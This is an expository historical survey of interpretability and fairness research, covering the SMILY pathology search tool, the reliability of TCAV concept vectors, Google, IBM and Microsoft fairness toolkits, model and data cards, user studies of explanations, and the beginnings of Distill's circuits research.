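SMILY represents each image as a point in a space of 128 dimensions and returns the nearest points. Users could crop the image to the part that mattered or mark good results to get more like them. They could also move sliders labeled with medical concepts such as "fused glands", which help to distinguish between grades of prostate cancer. Each slider controlled a concept vector. If q is the point for the pathologist's image and v is the vector, setting the slider to 0.5 makes the program search around a new point:

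q′ = q + 0.5v

Two pathologists labeled 100 images to define the concepts, but far fewer would have been enough. Vectors based on 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to those based on all the labels (1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles).

Early users exposed a flaw that a numerical check might have missed. When they asked for less of "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands, but the search sometimes returned tissue with no glands. The classifier had learned to distinguish fused glands from everything else, so the opposite direction could lead to any tissue without fused glands. The team then trained new vectors using examples of the opposing concept.

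Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the sliders rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 in those results and 2.6 in the others. Then 12 pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier diagnoses had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search tool. They rated the images found with SMILY more useful for diagnosis (4.7 versus 3.7) and said that SMILY took less effort to use. They also rated its capability higher (6 versus 4.7) and were more willing to continue using it in their practice (5.6 versus 2.7).

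Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they point out that detecting a subtle one would require a full clinical trial. Still, the doctors' trust rose without any evidence that their diagnoses improved, which can be dangerous. One pathologist worried about pushing the sliders toward a preferred answer, and Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. The ratings are for all of the tools together, so they don't show how much the concept sliders contributed.

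When the search returned something odd, the pathologists wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or had detected something they had missed. To find out, some used the tools to crop out the feature they suspected and searched again. The team concluded that people can learn how an opaque system behaves by experimenting with it, as well as by reading explanations of it.

Sliders of this kind change only the search query, not the network. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes a later use of concept vectors, in which researchers add them to a model's activations while it runs to steer it toward a trait such as honesty. This resembles a slider, but both ideas could have come from word embeddings.

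### Concepts that nobody thinks to ask about

TCAV can only test concepts that a person has thought of. An analyst must suspect that a network relies on captions before collecting captions to test for it. Kim helped measure how much this limitation matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to rely on irrelevant features. In one case, they added a hospital's tag only to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of age. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

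TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what they had planted, but it was less effective for the blur. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw TCAV results, SmoothGrad maps, or the training images that had most influenced the model, except for a control group that saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible irrelevant signals, but not others. No method helped people notice the problem without the warning, while only TCAV helped those who had been warned, and only when the signal was visible.

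This result supports both TCAV and the objection to it. People who knew what to look for did better with concepts than with saliency maps, which the 2017 study had not been able to show. But a check that works only for faults someone already suspects does not solve the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim had raised in discussing safety. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may be effective at exposing an unknown signal, and proposes a way to measure how well they do so.

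Kim and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They suggested that future methods might find concepts automatically, and that concepts from a network with superhuman abilities might help people improve their own abilities, which researchers later tried with chess grandmasters. Wenkmann and Garreau list several methods that don't need examples from people. One of them, ACE, came out in 2019, and two of its four authors, Kim and James Wexler, had also worked on TCAV. The human-centered researchers were therefore looking for concepts in a network's activations, as well as testing concepts that people supplied, before safety teams used sparse autoencoders to extract features from language models.

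### How reliable concept vectors are

Later research found that a concept vector also depends on the pictures used to learn it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to learn vectors for 32 concepts from each of two collections of labeled photographs. Each vector was fairly good at recognizing its concept in its own collection, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Two careful analysts who both ask about "ceiling" or "box" may therefore be testing different things if they use different pictures.

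Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that a concept's apparent effect on a class can also depend on which layer of the network is tested, and they recommend testing several. In a network trained on everyday photographs, stripes seemed to make the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Results from different layers completely contradicted each other on whether a concept helped or hurt a class in only about 2% of the cases they tested in that network.

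They also built artificial images to show how one concept can stand in for another. In one set, only triangles could be red. The network's task was to recognize striped triangles, for which color was irrelevant, and it correctly classified all 2,374 examples in the test images. TCAV still gave red a high score, because "red" and "triangle" had appeared together in training and the vector for "red" partly represented "triangle" too. Similarly, in the apron result, a high score for "female" might reflect the concept itself or something that often accompanies it in photographs, and TCAV can't distinguish between the two unless the analyst tests the alternatives. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that people should check for related concepts before using concept vectors, not that they should give them up.

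The choice of random pictures also affects the score. In the zebra example, a different random set might tilt the vector slightly, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.65, 0.76). The sensitivity of photograph D would change from 0.02 to −0.02, and the TCAV score would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under certain conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so ten times as many pictures cut it to a tenth. The score may not stabilize in the same way, because photographs with a sensitivity near zero can keep changing sign. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that a steadier vector need not give a steadier score. Averaging over many runs does help, which supports the procedure that Kim and colleagues originally recommended.

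Even reliable scores are useful only if people can absorb them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people. Participants recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to look for, but 57% when they had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or thousands.

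## Fairness tools and model documentation, 2016–2021

Google's visualization designers published on fairness several months before their first papers on saliency maps and concept vectors. The interactive essay *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, October 2016) put the reader in charge of a bank that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. It was an early fairness tool, software that shows how a model's errors and decisions differ between groups of people.

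### One cutoff for two groups

The bank in the essay lends to everyone whose score reaches a threshold. It earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so lending to people with a given score is profitable only if more than 70% of them repay. The essay uses two groups of simulated applicants, called blue and orange. A smaller made-up example shows its central point. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 50 in each group would repay.

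| Score | Blue: would repay / default | Orange: would repay / default |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 / 4 | 10 / 0 |
| 60 | 10 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
| 50 | 5 / 6 | 10 / 4 |
| 40 | 5 / 38 | 20 / 44 |

If the bank has to use a single threshold, 60 is the most profitable. At that threshold, the bank lends to 40 of the 50 blue people who would repay but only 20 of the 50 orange people who would, even though it ignores color.

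Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the mathematical paper behind the essay, proposed that these two rates should match. They called this condition equal opportunity:

Pr(approved | would repay, blue) = Pr(approved | would repay, orange)

The bank in the example can meet it by raising the blue threshold to 70 and lowering the orange one to 50.

| Rule | Blue threshold | Orange threshold | Reliable blue applicants approved | Reliable orange applicants approved | Profit |
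|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 60 | 60 | 80% | 40% | $12,400 |
| Highest profit | 60 | 50 | 80% | 60% | $12,600 |
| Equal opportunity | 70 | 50 | 60% | 60% | $11,000 |

Under equal opportunity, the bank makes 34 loans to blue people and 36 to orange people. Demographic parity would instead require the bank to lend to the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. Hardt and his co-authors objected that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other.

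They also argued that equal opportunity makes the bank bear the cost of an inaccurate score, and that the bank can pay for a better one. That is only partly true in this example, because ten blue people who would have repaid also lose their loans. It is also unclear whether American lending law would let a bank set different thresholds for different racial groups.

How much profit a lender gives up for fairness depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues tested the rules on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, with race as the group. A single threshold earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, but black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white people who would not. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% and demographic parity 69.8%. But in the essay's simulated data, equal opportunity was slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

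In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post announcing the paper, Hardt (2016) credits the Big Picture team with the interactive version. The team took the paper's existing criterion and gave readers two thresholds to drag and a running total of the profit, so that those who could not follow the proofs could see how each rule affected each group.

### Facets and the What-If Tool

Google released Facets, a tool for examining data rather than decisions, with the launch of PAIR in July 2017. Facets Overview lists every column of a data set with its average, its range and a small chart, and can put the most lopsided columns first. For a sample of US census records, it shows that about 90% of people had no capital gains, while a few had gains of up to $100,000. Facets Dive draws each record as a dot or a small picture, which users can sort and color by any column. CIO Dive, a trade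 publication, saw a commercial motive in the launch, because Google was betting heavily on AI and companies would want to be sure that the technology was sound before buying AI tools.

The same group then built a tool that combined Facets with a trained model. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it in *The What-If Tool* on two models that use census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user starts by picking one person and editing their record. In their example, a neural network gave a person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336, below the cutoff of 0.5. When the user changed the gains to $20,000 and ran the network again, the score rose to 0.991.

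The user can also ask for the most similar person who got the opposite prediction, called the nearest counterfactual. The tool finds this person by comparing records and adding up the differences across all features. For a number such as age, it divides the difference by the standard deviation, so a gap of ten years counts as 0.8 if the standard deviation is 12.5. For a category such as occupation, a match counts as 0, and a mismatch counts as the probability that two random records would have the same value.

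The nearest counterfactual in the example was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This was odd because raising capital gains had also led to the higher prediction. A chart of the score against capital gains showed that the network had learned to associate small gains with a low income and large gains with a high one, while having none did not necessarily indicate either.

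To compare groups, the user splits the records by one or two features, such as sex and race, and sees the accuracy and the false positive and false negative rates for each group. The tool can then set the groups' classification thresholds by any of five rules. Four are the strategies from the loan essay, and the fifth requires equal accuracy. The census data label men as high earners far more often than women, so demographic parity requires a higher threshold for men than for women. Wexler and colleagues say that generalizing the earlier work on loans was a significant motivation for the tool, which is direct evidence of that work's influence.

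The paper reports three real uses of the tool, including two that uncovered bugs. In one, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records to study a model that was already in service. The chart for one feature was flat for every record, although the researcher had expected the feature to matter a great deal. A bug had kept it from reaching the model. In the other, a software engineer compared two models that predicted a patient's later value on a health measure from an earlier one, and noticed that the first model's predictions were almost always larger. The code that prepared its data had swapped the first and last measurements. Ordinary error rates had not revealed this because the test data contained the same mistake.

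In the third use, which concerned fairness, students at MIT trained a simple model on Boston police stop records from a data set of more than 150,000 to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person stopped. The students had not planned to study individual officers, but for many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's ID number, apart from the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, race or gender. This finding describes the model's predictions, not police decisions directly. An officer's number could also stand for something else, such as the kind of assignment that officer usually had.

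Two of the three cases ended with a programmer fixing a bug unrelated to discrimination. Wexler and colleagues had first hoped to serve journalists, activists and civil society groups as well. Trials showed that using the tool required a trained model and a data set, so in practice its users were students, data scientists, engineers and product managers with some machine learning experience.

At first, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the dots on the screen, which visualization designers usually consider good practice. Users in the trials found the constant movement confusing, so the team replaced the dots in that view with plain tables and curves.

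### Toolkits from IBM and Microsoft

IBM and Microsoft released code libraries for fairness. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes IBM's library, which offered more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, drawn from eight published papers. The algorithms alter the training data, the training process, or the finished model's predictions. IBM included so many measures because no single one suits every situation and some contradict each other. The library also has an "explainer", which explains the results of fairness measurements rather than the model's reasoning.

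Microsoft's library, Fairlearn, began in May 2018 and became independent of the company in 2021. Its main component takes any measure of performance, such as an error rate, and calculates it separately for each group. Another component sets group thresholds by the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, according to Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) in *Fairlearn*. The same idea in Google's What-If Tool came from the same paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that Microsoft followed Google's designers. Weerts and colleagues are more modest about software than IBM had been, writing that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system and that the right response to an assessment is sometimes to argue against using the system at all.

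That caution came partly from research on the libraries' intended users. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed 267 more. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and one, Miroslav Dudík, also helped build Fairlearn. The group suspected that the available tools reflected the algorithms researchers already had rather than what product teams needed.

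In the interviews, most teams regarded data as the best place to intervene, whereas academic research mostly took the training data as given and tried to correct the model. Collecting more data was the most common remedy, used by 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. The measures in the toolkits also require data on each person's race or sex, which many teams did not have. Companies whose software is used in American schools, for example, are often not allowed to collect it.

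Teams also struggled to anticipate everything that might go wrong. One engineer told Holstein and colleagues that you find out about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". Once a team knew about a problem, it often could not isolate the cause, especially in models it regarded as "black boxes", and several teams had wasted a lot of time on dead ends. Some settled for a patch, including one team whose image captioning system kept labeling female doctors as nurses. It replaced both words with "healthcare professional".

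The study recruited partly from teams whose products had already attracted bad publicity, so its participants may have cared more about fairness than most. Even so, only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

In the survey, 68% of respondents said that a tool for simulating counterfactuals would be very or extremely useful, a description that fits the What-If Tool fairly well. Loan officers and others who know the subject but not the software got less help. *Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed interfaces of this kind, including those from all three companies, and found that most of the research had served data scientists and machine learning experts.

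### Model cards and data cards

Documentation could reach people who would never load a model into a tool. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model. A model card lists the model's developers, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data used to test it. Its most distinctive part is a set of test results broken down by groups of people and combinations of those groups.

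The reason for testing combinations of groups is a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated because it hired many women and many black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the black people were men who worked in its factories. A model can likewise have acceptable error rates for women and for darker-skinned people while failing badly for darker-skinned women.

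Mitchell and colleagues mention saliency maps and TCAV only as details a developer might add. A standard model card covers how well a model works and for whom, but not how it arrives at its answers. The format still spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 cards and found that having one moderately increased a model's downloads.

Google's accounts differ on who developed model cards. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, wrote as PAIR's leaders that "PAIR and Google Cloud developed model cards". Their post does not mention Margaret Mitchell or Timnit Gebru, the first and last of the nine authors on the model cards paper, who together led a different group, Google's Ethical AI team. None of PAIR's three founders was an author. The paper is earlier and more specific evidence than the post, so credit for the idea belongs to Mitchell, Gebru and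 their co-authors. PAIR and Google Cloud may well have developed it further, for instance in the example cards Google later put online, but the post gives no details.

PAIR has a much clearer claim to data cards, which document data sets as model cards document models. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a two-year project that produced 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. Mahima Pushkarna had worked on the What-If Tool and Andrew Zaldivar on model cards, so by then people from both lines of work were collaborating.

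Pushkarna and colleagues used methods typical of a human-centered group. They ran workshops, a focus group and a survey, and produced a template covering 31 aspects of a data set. When they asked 30 experts for examples of excellent documentation, nobody could supply one, though everybody could quickly point to terrible examples. Participants also complained that documents meant to create transparency were hard to understand because they were dense and assumed too much knowledge. In response, the researchers arranged each card so that the detail increases from left to right, and asked its makers to state what they don't know.

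### The Ethical AI team and the 2021 reorganization

By the time data cards appeared, neither Gebru nor Mitchell worked at Google. In December 2020 Gebru announced that the company had fired her. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the risks of large language models, and managers had told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research to meet the company's standards, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru agrees that she set conditions but denies that she resigned.

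Mitchell publicly criticized how Google had treated Gebru. In February 2021 Google fired her too, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. In the same week, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center for responsible AI within Google Research and moved the Ethical AI team into it.

PAIR later had a similar place in the company. By 2023, according to Dixon and Terry, it was part of a Google Research team called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. Because of the dispute, Google lost the two people most closely associated with model cards. But the dispute was about the review of a paper and the treatment of employees, and neither side's public account suggests that it changed anyone's research at Google on the insides of models.

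### Why the tools stayed outside the model

Almost all of this software treats a model as a box with inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues give reasons for this deliberate choice. Users often cannot access a model's internals, and a tool that ignores them works with any kind of model. Displaying the internals requires users to write special code for each kind of model, which people in the trials disliked.

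An auditor can check equal opportunity, a definition of fairness, by knowing only each person's group, the model's decision and what happened afterwards. Hardt, Price and Srebro called such tests "oblivious" and considered this a strength, since going further would require subjective interpretation or assumptions about causes.

Hardt and his co-authors also proved that oblivious tests have a limitation. One lender's score might combine an applicant's financial record with the language spoken at home, which reveals the applicant's group. Another lender's score might use only income, which determines who can repay but happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call the first score profiling and the second reasonable. Yet they constructed a pair of cases like these in which groups, scores and repayments follow exactly the same statistical pattern, so any oblivious test must pass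 both or fail both.

This is partly an argument for looking inside the model, since an auditor who could see that a score depended on language would learn something that a table of error rates doesn't show. But the proof also shows that even the values of all the input features don't settle the question unless somebody decides what those features mean and which of them cause repayment. A researcher who finds a feature inside a network has the same problem, as the high TCAV score for "female" in pictures of aprons showed.

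Some habits from the fairness tools carried over into interpretability, at least at Google. The best evidence is that by 2023 PAIR's Learning Interpretability Tool, a later program for examining models, included a version of the Dive display for sorting records into groups. Wexler and colleagues had also proposed adding gradients and TCAV to the What-If Tool, so they saw the two kinds of work as complementary.

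The case that fairness tools influenced interpretability research is weaker for testing altered inputs. Most experiments work by changing one thing and observing the result, and Wexler and colleagues cite earlier software that let users edit a record and watch the prediction change. Researchers who later altered activations inside language models did not need to get the idea from a fairness tool.

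## Microsoft and IBM study people using explanations, 2018–2021

While Google's researchers were developing concept vectors, a group at Microsoft Research tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works, as much of interpretability research assumed. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they couldn't choose afterwards which predictions to claim. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for experiments with people as one of several kinds of evidence, but the Microsoft group argued that users' behavior should define what counts as interpretable.

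### Apartment prices

Participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the multipliers, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. With one exception, the two versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment in the test, so participants got the same advice presented in different ways.

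The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the multipliers of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, which suggests that they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

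The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each extra bathroom, even when nobody would want one. People who could see the multipliers corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the multipliers showed why it was wrong. The result was the same with 750 new participants when the researchers cut prices to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country.

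In another experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers could then calculate how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates a price of $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to the prediction. The average weight was about the same for the simple, visible model as for the complex, hidden one. This time, seeing the multipliers did not make people worse at correcting the price of the unusual apartment.

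Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspected that the multipliers had overloaded people with information, causing them to miss the bathrooms. In the last experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Once again, people who saw the multipliers corrected the model less when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when there was one. This fits the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, since a warning about the bathrooms could help people whatever had distracted them. The team suggested that designers flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide a model's internals until someone asks to see them.

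### How an additive model shows its reasoning

A linear model has to value a third bathroom exactly as much as a first. An additive model avoids this by replacing each multiplier with a curve, which can rise, flatten or fall. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe Microsoft's free software for building such models, along with other interpretability tools. The general form is:

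g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ might be a person's age and f₁ the curve for age. To make a prediction, the program looks up the height of each curve at that person's value and adds the heights to a constant, β₀. The function g puts the outcome on a scale where the heights can be added, which for a yes-or-no question is usually the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and its constant is −1.5. The curves give one woman +0.8 for her age, +0.6 for her education and +0.3 for her working hours. Adding these to the constant gives 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 55%. A bar chart of the three contributions shows why the model gave that answer, and a plot of the age curve shows how age affects the prediction for everyone.

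Microsoft's version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns the curves through many small adjustments, one feature at a time. It can also add terms for pairs of features, though this makes the model less simple. On one set of census records, it matched the best of the four rival methods that Nori and colleagues tested, and it performed nearly as well as the best methods on four other data sets. It took somewhat longer to train. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still treats it as a leading example of its kind and proposes improvements.

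The explanation of an additive model is exact because the curves are the model, whereas a saliency map can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. But additive models suit tables, where each column means something by itself. A reader would learn almost nothing about how a model recognizes a dog from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

### Data scientists and planted errors

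Microsoft had already studied people using additive models. For *Gamut* (2019), Fred Hohman, Rich Caruana and others built an interactive display of these models and watched professional data scientists use it. They found that data scientists had different reasons for interpreting a model and adapted their explanations to the audience. The participants liked the display enough to ask to use it in their own work.

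Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether such tools help data scientists find mistakes. Three of the six researchers, including Caruana, had helped to build InterpretML. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then planted examples of these problems in census records from 1994 and gave 11 people who worked with machine learning the data, a trained model and a tool. Six used InterpretML's additive model, and five used SHAP, a program that uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for each of a trained model's predictions among the features.

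| Problem | Example in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60 and so on | 3 of 11 |
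| Too few examples | Request to improve the model using 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

The researchers counted a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it. Even so, the average participant noticed fewer than three of the six. The false ages created a sharp spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. One participant concluded that the spike made sense, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

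A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools, found similar habits. Kaur and colleagues showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but considered it about as ready for use as other participants did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not, and few in any group mentioned suspicions. One person explained the manipulated charts by saying that a college degree, a spouse and a full-time job indicated a high income.

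People using the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than people using SHAP. This result favors Microsoft's own software, but the comparison is imperfect because SHAP was explaining a different model of similar accuracy. Both groups rated their models about equally ready for use, but across the whole survey, people who read the charts more accurately tended to give lower ratings. Few people understood either tool well, and only 5.6% accurately explained what the score on the chart for a single prediction meant.

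### Advice from an AI as accurate as its user

Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The explanations had only brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, and letting the AI decide alone would have worked better.

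In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For each kind of review, the researchers picked 50 examples of which the AI got 42 (84%) right. Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they could not get it by copying the AI.

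One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that most influenced the answer or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, more than either alone. Those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%, which was not a significant change. The average combined opposite effects on beer reviews and logic questions, where an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was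 wrong, perhaps because those errors were easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues tried to solve the problem by also showing explanations for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written by people did no better than the automatic highlights. The researchers concluded that an explanation should help people judge whether an answer is right, and that many existing methods are designed only to make the answer convincing.

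### The questions users ask at IBM

In *Questioning the AI*, IBM researchers Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 people who worked on the company's AI products, mostly designers and user researchers, to learn what users wanted to know. Before the interviews, they sorted existing explanation methods into nine kinds of question the methods could answer, including why the AI gave an answer, why it didn't give another, and what would have to change for the answer to be different. They wrote these questions on cards and asked each participant which ones users raised.

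The interviews produced 170 questions from users, 124 of which fit the cards. The researchers added the rest, along with new versions of the familiar questions, to create a "question bank" that a product team can work through when deciding what to explain. Designers often ranked questions about a particular answer highest. To the researchers' surprise, designers repeatedly ranked questions about accuracy lowest, partly because users can't do much with a percentage.

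Users often asked for the reasons behind an AI's answer so they could decide what to do next. A supply chain manager can do nothing if a delivery will be late because of the weather, but might be able to fix a different cause with a phone call. Many people also wanted to know why the AI had not given the answer they expected. Existing methods handled this question badly. In one example, a tool could report that jeans wouldn't sell because they were boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better.

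Liao and colleagues distinguish between helping users trust an AI to the right degree and raising their trust. Product teams often worried that customers trusted the AI too little, and wanted explanations so that more people would use it. A company with that goal has little reason to object if an explanation is merely convincing. However, the researchers spoke only to IBM designers, not to users, so the question bank is a guide to what users might ask rather than a measurement of what they need.

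### Misplaced trust and its limits

All three Microsoft studies found that people can see an explanation and still trust a model wrongly. In the apartment experiments, people understood the model well enough to predict its answers, but this didn't help them catch its worst error. Most of Kaur's data scientists did not properly understand the charts that reassured them. Clearer charts might help with that problem, but they would not have helped the people pricing apartments, who already understood their model.

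Experts may use explanations better than the online workers in the apartment and review studies did, but the evidence is mixed. Bansal's team mentions an additive model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who saw this in the model's explanations suspected that something was wrong. In Kaur's study, most of the data scientists missed the false ages, though those who had worked with machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model.

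The tasks were also artificial. Participants spent minutes or perhaps an hour with an unfamiliar model and lost little if they were wrong. In a company, people in several roles have to agree on what they need to understand about a model, which *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) set out to study. A good tutorial may also help people use explanations. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that most of ten machine learning practitioners successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions about a model, and argues that every such tool should come with a well-designed tutorial. But Kaur's participants also had a tutorial, and answering questions with a tool is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

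The best defense of explanations is that engineers can use them to find faults before anyone relies on the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that a black box would have been harder to debug than their own model. They could invent the three-bathroom apartment because they had seen the $350,000 multiplier and knew it would cause the model to err. The multipliers were very useful to the researchers, who had time and were looking for a weakness, even though they did not help the participants. Kaur's study suggests that data scientists easily lose this advantage when they examine a model without knowing what might be wrong with it. Kim and her co-authors later found the same with TCAV, which helped only the people they had warned.

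### Early circuits research

There is little sign that mechanistic researchers at first took these results as a warning about their own explanations. *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced circuits research, appeared in Distill in March 2020, before Kaur's conference paper and Bansal's study. It could have cited only the apartment experiments, first posted in 2018, and the IBM interviews, posted in January 2020. Its discussion of how to evaluate interpretability does not use the findings of either, even if its bibliography includes one of them.

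That discussion does cover user studies. Chris Olah, the essay's main author, writes that researchers with a background in human-computer interaction may want to evaluate methods this way, while others want a benchmark. He proposes borrowing the standards of natural science instead, and making claims about a network that an experiment could prove false. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights are edited. He objects that existing standards tend to test "whether an interpretability method is useful rather than whether we're learning true statements". The essay shows that Olah's team knew of the human-centered approach to evaluation and chose another, but it is not evidence that any of the four studies influenced them.

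The four studies also did little to answer the question Olah's team was asking. They concerned tables of data, highlighted words and commercial products, and none examined a network's activations. User experiments can show whether a description of a circuit helps people, but not whether the description is true.

The researchers were linked more by personal contact than by citations between their papers. Kaur's and Liao's teams both cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, so Google's work on evaluation reached Microsoft and IBM. The acknowledgments of *Zoom In* thank Martin Wattenberg for comments on how the essay framed its questions about science. They also include Fred Hohman, who had worked on Gamut, in a long list of colleagues thanked for support and comments. The acknowledgments don't describe either man's comments or indicate whether they changed the essay.

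## The journal Distill and the start of circuits research, 2017–2021

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, a co-author of the TensorFlow Playground paper, launched the journal Distill in 2017. Over the next four years, they and their collaborators published a series of articles there on what happens inside image classifiers, including *Zoom In*, of which Olah was the main author. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of that series.

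### Research debt

Olah and Carter (2017) explained in *Research Debt* why they thought the field needed such a journal. Programmers talk about technical debt when code that was quick to write makes later work harder. Olah and Carter argued that researchers create a similar debt when they publish ideas without digesting them or explaining them well, because everyone who wants to build on those ideas then has to struggle through the papers.

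Part of their argument is arithmetic. The author explains an idea once, but every reader has to make the effort to understand it, so the total effort for N readers is roughly:

a + bN

Putting more effort into an explanation can reduce the effort each reader needs to understand it. If a researcher spends ten extra hours on a diagram that saves each of 500 readers six minutes, the readers save 50 hours in total. When each reader needs too much effort, people cope by specializing more narrowly, and the field becomes fragmented.

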